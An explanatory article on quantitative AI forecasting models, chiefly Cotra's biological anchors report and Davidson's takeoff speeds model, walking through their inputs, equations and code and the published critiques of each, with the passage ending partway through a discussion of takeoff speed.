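# Critiques and revisions of quantitative AI forecasting models

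## Six forecasting models and the parts of a model that can be challenged

A quantitative AI forecasting model is a set of equations that uses measurements and guesses about artificial intelligence to calculate a year, a speed, or an amount of economic growth. Since 2020, several groups have published such models with their assumptions and often their code, and other people have criticized them in detail. Much of the published criticism concerns six of these models.

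The oldest model is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which most people call Bio Anchors. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the human brain as a guide to how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the world, and then estimated when somebody could pay for it. Her colleague Tom Davidson built on the report in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), where he asked how long the transformation would take once it was under way.

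The next two models are closely linked. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported how the length of tasks AI can complete has grown. A month later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released a timelines model to accompany its scenario *AI 2027*. One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend until AI can do the work of a top programmer.

The last two models come from economics. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add little to American productivity within ten years. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, released GATE, a simulator in which spending on AI, automation and economic growth reinforce one another.

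### Units and terms

The compute models measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total over a training run measures how much computation went into an AI system. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, performs 10^23 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly that much, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

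Because the numbers are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra's median estimates for one family of hypotheses spanned seven orders of magnitude, from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, because of a single uncertain quantity, the amount of data the AI needs before it can tell whether a change to itself has helped.

Better algorithms let the same hardware do more. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Growth rates multiply too. If each year AI developers use 3.6 times as much physical compute and algorithmic progress makes each FLOP 3.0 times as useful, effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year, or more than 100 over two years. (The 10.7 figure is from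 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*; the rounded factors multiply to 10.8.)

METR's unit is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. If an AI succeeds on half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on shorter tasks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it takes three doublings, or 21 months, to go from one hour to eight. The "effective horizon length" in Cotra's report is a different quantity, the data requirement described above.

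Acemoglu's estimate is of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If a laundry used to wash 100 loads and now washes 103 with the same staff and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 3%. Acemoglu's upper limit, a rise of about 0.7% over ten years, is roughly 0.07% a year.

Most of these forecasts assign probabilities to a range of possible answers, so quoting only the median leaves out most of the forecast. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the 10th percentile is the value with a tenth of the probability below it. In Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, the 10th percentile of her forecast is 2031 and the median is 2052. About 22% of the probability is on dates after 2100 or on never.

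To get such a spread, modellers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. As a simplified example, AI might need to improve by either two or four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and gain either half an order of magnitude or a whole one each year. If all four combinations are equally likely, they give 2, 4, 4 and 8 years, with a median of 4 and a range of 2 to 8.

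The median of a simulation can differ from the result of a single run with the modeller's preferred inputs. In Davidson's single run, going from partial to full automation took about five years. The median in his simulation was about three years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.8 and 12.5. Part of the difference arose because some of the sampled inputs made full automation easy to reach, which ruled out a long gap between partial and full automation.

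### What each model forecasts

The table gives each answer as its author first published it. Several have moved a good deal since.

| Model | Author and date | Question | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra, July 2020 | When could a project afford the compute to train a transformative AI? | Median about 2050 |
| Takeoff speeds | Davidson, June 2023 | How long from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them? | Median about 3 years |
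| Time horizon trend | METR, March 2025 | How fast is the length of task that AI can complete growing? | Doubling about every seven months since 2019 |
| AI 2027 timelines | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | When will the leading AI company have a superhuman coder? | Median August 2027, from the time horizon method with the inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers |
| Macroeconomic estimate | Acemoglu, 2024 | How much will AI raise US total factor productivity in ten years? | At most about 0.7% in total |
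| GATE | Epoch AI, March 2025 | How would AI investment, automation and growth develop together? | No single forecast; the default settings produce growth far above today's |

The rows describe different events, so the last column does not show that forecasts moved from 2050 to 2027 in five years.

Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra asked only when a single project could obtain enough compute to train such AI, which could happen some time before anyone succeeded in building it.

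Davidson's end point is AI that could "readily" automate every cognitive task, by which he means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they tried. Whether they do try is another matter. His model also produces an arrival year, with a median of 2043 for AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He set this beside 2053 for Bio Anchors. The comparison is fair as these things go, since he kept Cotra's distribution for the compute that training requires and changed other parts of the model. (The years 2050, 2052 and 2053 all refer to the same forecast by Cotra. According to Epoch AI, she settled on 2050 because a round number avoids suggesting too much precision.)

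A superhuman coder is a much narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* repeats the original definition, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The event takes place inside one company, possibly in a year when the rest of the economy looks much as before, so a person could consistently expect it in 2027 and transformative AI a decade later.

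METR's trend becomes a forecast of an event only when someone chooses a task length that matters and extends the line to it. The AI 2027 modellers did this, and had to decide how long the task had to be and whether the line would stay straight.

Acemoglu's 0.7% is a forecast of how much AI will have raised productivity after ten years. Davidson's takeoff starts at the 20% mark, which already corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The two estimates reflect a real disagreement about how much work AI can take over, but they don't directly contradict each other, because Davidson's figure describes what AI could add rather than what it will have added, and it isn't tied to a ten-year period.

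### Five parts a critic can attack

Each of these answers depends on data, inputs that the modeller drew from the data or guessed, a structure of equations that combines the inputs, code that carries out the calculation, and an interpretation of the result. The remedy depends on which of these a critic challenges. A modeller can replace an input in minutes but may need to build a new model if the structure is wrong.

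Inputs are the easiest part of a model to see. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Cotra's median forecast was 2090 with her conservative inputs, 2050 with her best guess and 2040 with her aggressive inputs. The input that later drew most attention was algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. Together with smaller differences in other inputs, this raises the growth of effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year. Davidson's best guess was that effective compute must grow by four orders of magnitude for AI to go from 20% to 100% automation. That takes a little over seven years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, and a little under four at 10.7-fold.

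A model's structure is the choice of which quantities it includes and how they affect one another. Davidson's report shows how much structure can change a forecast, because he built his answer in stages and gave the result at each one. With the gap held at four orders of magnitude, a simple division gave eight years. The figure rose to about twelve when he modelled human investment more carefully and added some bottlenecks, and fell to about five when he let AI speed up the research that improves AI. A critic who thinks he left out an important bottleneck is therefore objecting to the model's structure, and changing the existing inputs will not answer the objection. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a structural objection to Bio Anchors from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He argued that Cotra should have used distributions that change over time, rather than single fixed values,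 for core quantities such as the time in which the price of compute halves. He thought the fixed values made the model overconfident, whichever ones she chose.

A model's code can also be challenged, because it may not do what the modeller described. The AI 2027 timelines model had a bug in the part that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research at intermediate levels of ability. An outside critic found it, and in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* the modellers estimated that fixing it moved the median about nine months later, without any change in their views about AI. Outsiders can find such errors only if the model is published, and modellers in this field have been fairly open. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced Bio Anchors, pointed readers to a quantitative model in Python and warned that the report might well contain errors.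 Davidson's model has a public web page where anyone can enter their own numbers.

An input can also match its source exactly and still be misleading if the underlying data are poor. The AI 2027 modellers took their growth rate for time horizons from METR and describe METR's series as a single, noisily measured trend that joins three sets of test tasks with different properties. If joining the sets distorts the slope, every forecast that extends the slope has the same error, even if its equations are sound.

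Weak data and a doubtful input can be hard to separate. Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She then slowed this to one halving every two to three years, because she expected progress on a transformative AI to be harder than progress on a narrow test. A critic could challenge the data by arguing that image recognition was the wrong thing to measure, or challenge her judgement of the input by arguing that she should not have slowed the rate. Both objections would move the forecast in the same direction.

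The last part that can be challenged is the interpretation of the output, since the public may misread even a sound model. In a comparison for the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar described Bio Anchors as a model of the probability that the compute for transformative AI would be attainable in a given year. A reader who takes 2050 as the year the AI arrives has added a step that Cotra did not model. Cotra seems to have worried about such misreadings from the start, as she asked people not to share key graphs on social media while the estimates were still changing. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Bio Anchors but still found the method useful because he took it to mark out a range of plausible dates, a view he summarized in the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On that reading, showing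 that the median is off by ten years does little to undermine the forecast. This makes the forecast harder to refute, but it also means that a defender who reads it this way cannot then quote the median as a prediction.

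## Arguments about method: the biological anchors report, 2020 to 2022

Cotra's critics in 2021 and 2022 mostly questioned whether a calculation like hers can predict anything. Judging their arguments requires knowing how she used estimates about the brain to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

### From a brain to a date

The report starts from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had put it between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review from 2022, gives one of his reasons: a brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing performs perhaps one FLOP. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central value and assumed that an engineered system would need ten times as much, partly based on how other human designs compare with their natural counterparts. Her central estimate for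 transformative AI was therefore about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed.

The AI also has a size, which researchers measure in parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. Size matters because a bigger network needs more training data. She put the pieces together in one formula:

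training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the stretch of experience needed to judge a change to the AI. The bracket gives the number of such stretches the AI needs. Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from the behaviour of existing networks.

Her own small example was an AI that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, about 3 × 10^9 parameters and a horizon of one hour, with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. These values imply about 65 billion hours of play and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. She wasn't surprised that nobody had paid to train one.

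Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible. A customer service AI gets useful feedback almost at once, since most of what it has to learn is how to continue a sentence sensibly. But she thought a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and the standard training method of 2020 was far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to learn the game StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. She guessed that researchers would have to use meta-learning, which means training an AI to be good at learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, with feedback only about once a generation, so the horizon might be months or years.

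She also had reasons to expect less. Human trainers can reward behaviour that they know will be useful later, as parents do with homework. Long tasks may break into short steps of reasoning. The parts of a skill that unfold over years may be simple enough to need few examples.

Cotra built a toy model that shows how much the training requirement depends on the effective horizon, H. A share q of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on up to about 32 subjective years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, the guess for q can change the training requirement by a factor of roughly 150,000. Cotra dealt with the problem by splitting the neural network hypothesis into three classes, with typical horizons of about half a minute, nine hours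 and one year.

Cotra also used three other anchors. One was based on a human lifetime. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra doubted that this was the right comparison. She raised the figure to 10^27 to allow for the cruder designs of 2020, and then to 10^28 when she gave less weight to the lowest values.

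For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Sempere (2022) quotes the calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. About 10^21 animals are alive at any time, each computing as little as a nematode worm, which gives 10^25 FLOP per second. Multiplying by 10^16 seconds gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. Training Google's large language model PaLM, a leading system of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, so the anchor is nearly 17 orders of magnitude higher.

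The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon, but replaces the brain's parameters with the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of the human genome. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor too, because if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the AI that learns new video games would cost a couple of million dollars to train, and somebody should have built one by 2020.

| Anchor | Median training requirement in 2020, FLOP | Weight |
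|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The FLOP values are Cotra's, and the weights are as Astral Codex Ten lists them. The weights add up to 90% because, according to Epoch AI, Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

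Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for training every two to three years, up to a total reduction of about two orders of magnitude for the short horizon anchor and three for the genome anchor. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. It had recently been halving only every three or four years, but Astral Codex Ten reports that she had heard good things about the next chips. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of a country's GDP.

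A simplified run, with one value for each input and the medium horizon anchor, shows how these trends combine. In 2020 the AI needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which would cost $3 × 10^17, thousands of times the world's yearly output. By 2047 the requirement has halved nine times, to about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, and a dollar buys about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the cost is about $330 billion. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of GDP in 2047 is about $470 billion. The cost first falls below 1% of GDP during 2046.

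Cotra did this for the whole spread of requirements, which gave her the 10% chance by 2031 and the median of 2052. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried his own inputs in her spreadsheet. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in hardware prices and faster improvement in algorithms. The median moved only to about 2065. This is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it seems, because some of his changes pushed the median in opposite directions.

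### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The essay is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and several invented characters, one of whom is called OpenPhil. He thought nobody could predict when AI would arrive from such a number, however carefully it was worked out, so he had little interest in whether 10^16 or 10^41 was right.

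His reason was that brains, evolution and engineers use computation in different ways, so the amount one of them used is no guide to how much another will need. He drew an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will appear once computers can draw 20 watts. He thought the comparison with evolution was just as bad. Astral Codex Ten describes the contrast as one between scientists trying to figure things out in laboratories and nematodes being eaten by other nematodes.

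Yudkowsky also cited an earlier forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would match people between 2010 and 2020, when a supercomputer would be as powerful as a brain. In the dialogue, OpenPhil objects that Moravec made an obvious mistake, since he counted the computation needed to run a brain but forgot the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky answers that this looks obvious only to somebody who grew up with deep learning. Moravec assumed that enough computation would make the methods he could imagine work, and Yudkowsky thinks Cotra did the same with the methods of 2020.

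Yudkowsky expected Cotra's parameters to be irrelevant to whatever system came first. If AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would have used a route that nobody in 2021 knew how to take. If it arrived in 2025, they might have used a known route, but the early date would make the model wrong. OpenPhil replies that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky objects that this term, a steady halving of the compute required every two or three years, describes the gradual improvement of a method, while he was talking about its replacement.

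Yudkowsky's essay jokingly cites "Platt's law", after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky suggested that the model had so many adjustable inputs that it simply produced the date people find comfortable. Astral Codex Ten had a similar worry, because Cotra's anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050.

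### Whether Karnofsky's reply meets it

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the essay attacks assumptions Cotra never made. It quotes her argument that by the time her brute-force route to AI is affordable, someone will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. An unforeseen method would then make AI arrive earlier than her calculation implies, but the calculation would still give a rough latest date, which Karnofsky called a soft upper bound.

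The quotations settle part of the dispute, because they show that Cotra had considered a change of method, and Yudkowsky's OpenPhil often talks as if she hadn't. But a latest date for AI's arrival is compatible with nearly everything Yudkowsky believed, since he expected it sooner. Karnofsky partly admitted this when he wrote that the report gives people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology no argument for changing their minds.

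However, Cotra used her result as more than a bound. In the passages that Karnofsky quotes, she says the model probably gives too high a probability for the near future, when factors other than computation may delay AI, and too low a probability for the distant future, when another route to AI may have opened. She then treats the output as a rough central estimate, and concedes that she is mentally combining many considerations that a more careful analysis would separate. Whether the two errors cancel is a matter of judgement, which measurements of the brain cannot inform. The reply therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's argument as an objection to the median of 2052.

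The bound has a weak point of its own, which is that the brute-force route has to work. Yudkowsky doubted it. He suspected that a network of the GPT type, scaled up to Cotra's size, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the existing designs probably would work, given decades of further ideas, and remarked that Yudkowsky had spent little of his essay on the question. That is a fair description of the essay, but the whole bound rests on this premise and Karnofsky didn't spend long on it either. (In retrospect, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with being right about scaling.)

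On evolution, Karnofsky argued that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, so its total matters as a ceiling even if it is a poor central guess. One commenter objected that human research takes a different path through the possible designs, and that the length of one path tells us nothing about the length of another. Karnofsky didn't think the difference was enough to defeat a claim that one process will need no more than the other. As a claim about ceilings this seems right, though 10^41 FLOP is so high a ceiling that it does little to narrow the date. (The figure of 10^43 in their exchange belongs to another of Yudkowsky's invented characters.)

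Karnofsky's defence of Moravec is less convincing. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and he found Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere close. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner, so the forecast should look even better to him. But Moravec's window had closed before they argued about it, and if Karnofsky's median was right, Moravec was off by at least forty years. Since AI had not yet arrived, one could call Moravec's forecast a success only by already accepting another forecast of when it would.

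Platt's law held up worst under criticism. Karnofsky pointed out that some readers of the report had medians of fifteen years or less, so the report did not force its readers to the comfortable answer that the law predicts. A commenter who fitted a line to past forecasts found that it matched the law poorly. The match improved when he left out every prediction later than 2100, a step he himself called arbitrary.

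The objection Karnofsky took most seriously came from a reader who had worked on tests for language AI. The reader said Cotra allowed for progress in computation in some detail but dealt only briefly with the supply of training data and environments. Text from the internet suits a system that learns to predict the next word, but nobody knew what data would teach a machine to do science, or even how to measure whether it was learning.

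Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation could spend another billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year, solely to build training material. The reader answered that we notice the datasets money can buy because those are the ones people have made. Karnofsky agreed that data could be a major obstacle and that the report would be much stronger if it covered data more fully. He kept his dates, mainly because he expected effort to shift to data once computation was plentiful. If he was wrong about that, even the soft upper bound is too early. This possibility undermines the bound more directly than a new paradigm would.

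### Mixing, hardware and fixed inputs

Other critics accepted the general approach but objected to how Cotra carried it out. David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra gives each anchor a weight and adds up the results, so her final distribution keeps some probability near 10^28 FLOP and some near 10^41. One could instead treat the anchors as noisy measurements of a single quantity. Two bell-shaped estimates would then combine into one that lies between them, closer to the more precise one, and is narrower than either.

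On that approach, the lifetime and evolution anchors, if equally precise on a logarithmic scale, would give an answer between 10^34 and 10^35, with very little probability near either anchor. The choice of method matters a good deal for the estimated chance of AI in the near future, because that chance comes largely from the low anchors. Cotra's mixture makes more sense if the anchors are rival theories, as she presents them, because averaging two rival theories gives an answer that neither supports.

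The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the result rests on continued hardware progress. In the simplified run above, the AI becomes affordable in 2046 if the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and in 2051 if it halves every 3.5 years, which was closer to recent experience. If prices stop falling, the date is about 2074, assuming algorithms keep improving for fifty years. If those improvements are also capped at three orders of magnitude, the AI doesn't become affordable this century. The forecast therefore depends to a large extent on the price of chips, and would do so whichever anchor Cotra had preferred.

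Hobbhahn also objected to Cotra's use of fixed values. She gave the training requirement a very wide range, but each version of her forecast uses single numbers for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve. To account for uncertainty about those rates, she published conservative and aggressive versions, whose medians are fifty years apart. The best-guess distribution doesn't include that uncertainty, so readers who looked only at that version saw less uncertainty than Cotra had.

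Cotra had anticipated his call for distributions that change over time. She expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable in later years, but she left this refinement out.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn built his own version of the model. His median was 2036, and he considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. For his personal estimate, he adjusted the anchor weights to account for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and he told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. He was open about this, but the adjustment means readers cannot tell from his forecast how much the distributions alone would have changed Cotra's.

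### Cotra's 2022 update

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled that in 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. In August 2022 she also moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, a personal forecast she made without building a new model.

Two of her reasons were based on new evidence. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, with no major counterexample, and progress in some areas had been surprisingly fast.

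Her other reasons came from rethinking the framework. Her bar for transformative AI was now more specific and somewhat lower. She had come to think that meta-learning might be unnecessary, which removes the main argument for horizons of months or years and shifts weight from 10^38 FLOP towards 10^31. She also gave separate weight to the idea that a scaled-up GPT model might be enough, which in 2020 she had included in a range of horizons from one second to about 17 minutes. Finally, she accounted for early AI successes attracting more money and speeding up research, which the report's fixed curves had left out.

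Public criticism seems to explain little of the ten-year shortening of Cotra's timelines. Yudkowsky had wanted shorter timelines, but his arguments from Moravec's record and the prospect of an unknown method were not among her reasons. She also grew more confident that GPT-like systems might suffice, whereas he expected them to stall. Hobbhahn wrote after the update and said that his disagreements still applied to it. The update most closely matches the general complaint that her inputs were too rigid, since using a curve that responds to AI's success is one way to make them more flexible. Slower hardware progress, a possibility nostalgebraist had raised, would have made her median later.

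## Inspecting structure and code: the 2023 takeoff speeds model

In Bio Anchors, chips and algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, whereas in Davidson's takeoff speeds model they improve faster when people spend more on research and when AI does some of the work. Davidson's forecast therefore depends on many more assumptions, some visible only in the code. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the institute coded the model, ran the simulations and built a public website for it. Critics could therefore use the model to test their objections.

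### How the model produces a takeoff

The calculation starts from the compute needed to train an AI that could do every cognitive task. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson puts this at 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He assumed such an AI would take ten times as much compute as transformative AI as Cotra defines it. With his effective FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude, 20% automation would take 10^32 FLOP.

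He had only weak evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. A 10% bigger human brain goes with about five extra IQ points, and extending that relationship ("heroically", as he put it) suggests only one or two. He settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

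The model runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying algorithm quality, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on that run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do.

In the model, investment grows at roughly its earlier pace until AI can do 6% of tasks, a point Davidson calls "wake-up". (A footnote to the same summary gives 3% instead of 6%, perhaps a leftover from an earlier version.) By then AI could add about $3 trillion a year to the world economy, and he expected investors to notice. After wake-up, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every three years.

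Research budgets grow faster too, especially for hardware, where yearly growth rises from about 4% to 17%. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, a doubling of cumulative spending brings only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Better chips still come slowly, because a faster-growing yearly budget takes years to make much difference to cumulative spending.

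AI also starts to do the research. Suppose it can do half of the research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output per task. AI labour is so plentiful that output on its own half can grow further, but the human half limits the overall gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, research becomes between two and eight times as fast. If AI does a share x of the tasks, the speed-up is between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3, so it is at most about twofold at 20% and 64-fold at 75%. The exponent of 3 depends on how easily AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, which researchers have since tried to measure.

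Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, which speeds up research again. In the simulations, this loop shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson got the same factor from a simple calculation. If u is the share of tasks AI cannot yet do, and progress runs at a speed of 1/u, then going from u = 0.8 to u = 0 takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units of time. At a constant speed of 1, it would take 0.8 units, 2.5 times as long.

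### Why some accounts give 2040 and others 2043

With the website's default settings, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in about 2040. But the Open Philanthropy summary gives 2044 for a single run with Davidson's preferred inputs.

The difference probably comes from whether an AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. OpenAI had found that letting a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Davidson calculated that by the time anybody could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. A somewhat weaker AI might then do the same work with far more computation per task. Including this trade-off brings the date forward by about five years, and the website appears to include it by default.

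The 2043 figure is the median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. Their spread is much wider than the difference between 2040 and 2043. A tenth reach full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth don't reach it this century.

Much of the spread comes from the training requirement. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to about 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. One commenter on his work thought most AI safety researchers would choose a value near 10^31, which would make Davidson's 10^36 extreme. But this objection is to an input, and anyone who agrees with it can change the number on the website.

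### An assumption in the code

A critic who read the code found an assumption that users cannot change by adjusting the model's inputs. Users can set the compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% automation. The code then calculates the compute needed for every other level of automation from those two numbers, including levels below 20%.

It does so by taking the seventh root of the gap, which it calls "unit", and dividing the requirement for full automation, which it calls "top", by a power of unit. For 5% automation the formula is:

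requirement = top / unit^9.5

With Davidson's best guesses, top is 10^36 and the gap is 10^4, so unit is 10^(4/7), or about 3.7. The requirement for 5% automation is then about 10^30.6 FLOP. Suppose a user decides the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but has no new opinion about the first 20%. The user raises top to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7, which makes unit exactly 10.

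| Share of tasks automated | Power of unit | FLOP with top 10^36, gap 10^4 | FLOP with top 10^39, gap 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The 20% requirement stays the same, as the user intended, but the 5% requirement falls by a factor of about twelve. The code interpolates linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale, so the requirement for 6%, where wake-up happens, falls by a factor of about ten. Making the last tasks harder therefore brings the investment surge forward by about two and a half years.

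A forecaster could have a good reason to make this change. AlphaStar had about as many parameters as GPT-1, an early language model, but took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train. AlphaStar relied on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. The forecaster might conclude that the hardest tasks will need large amounts of reinforcement learning, while language models can manage the first 20%. That would be no reason to think the easiest 5% of tasks are easier than they seemed.

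The opposite change has an equally odd effect. If 20% automation still takes 10^32 FLOP, but a clever trick would then be enough to automate the rest, the gap almost disappears, `unit` falls to about 1, and the code also raises the requirement for the easiest tasks to nearly 10^32. This delays wake-up by three years, even though the user has changed only an opinion about the hard tasks.

The code does what Davidson designed it to do. He commented on a draft of the critique and defended the link between the two halves of the range, arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, one should expect them to be more bunched below it too. This is reasonable if a user widens the gap because tasks in general seem more varied than before, but the critic is right if the user widens it because of an obstacle that affects only the hardest tasks, as in the reinforcement learning example.

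The code also fits poorly with Davidson's full report, where he expected the distance from 1% to 20% automation to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. With his own inputs, the code makes the first distance about 1.9 orders of magnitude and the second four. When the critic adjusted the lower levels to match Davidson's stated view, the model's timelines shortened by a little over two years.

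The critic also wrote a replacement, in which each level below 20% requires a fixed fraction of the compute for 20%. In the example with harder final tasks, wake-up stays where it was and takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original. In the example with the clever trick, full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier than with Davidson's best guesses, while the original code brings it forward by little more than one year. The replacement also has a weakness, because widening the gap no longer affects how the model spaces the easier tasks.

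The critic chose the fractions to reproduce Davidson's best-guess requirements, so the two versions nearly agree with the default inputs, and the objection barely changes the 2040 figure. It matters for visitors who enter their own numbers. It also matters for the median of 2043, because the gap between the versions varies from one simulation to the next. The critic tested only single runs, so it is unclear how far that median would move.

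### Whether results about the model hold for the world

Davidson concluded from the model that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI (AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional) if the compute needed for AGI stays the same. A wider gap between the compute needed to do 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed for AGI then means that AI reaches 20% with less compute, so investment surges sooner and AI starts to help with research sooner. He found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

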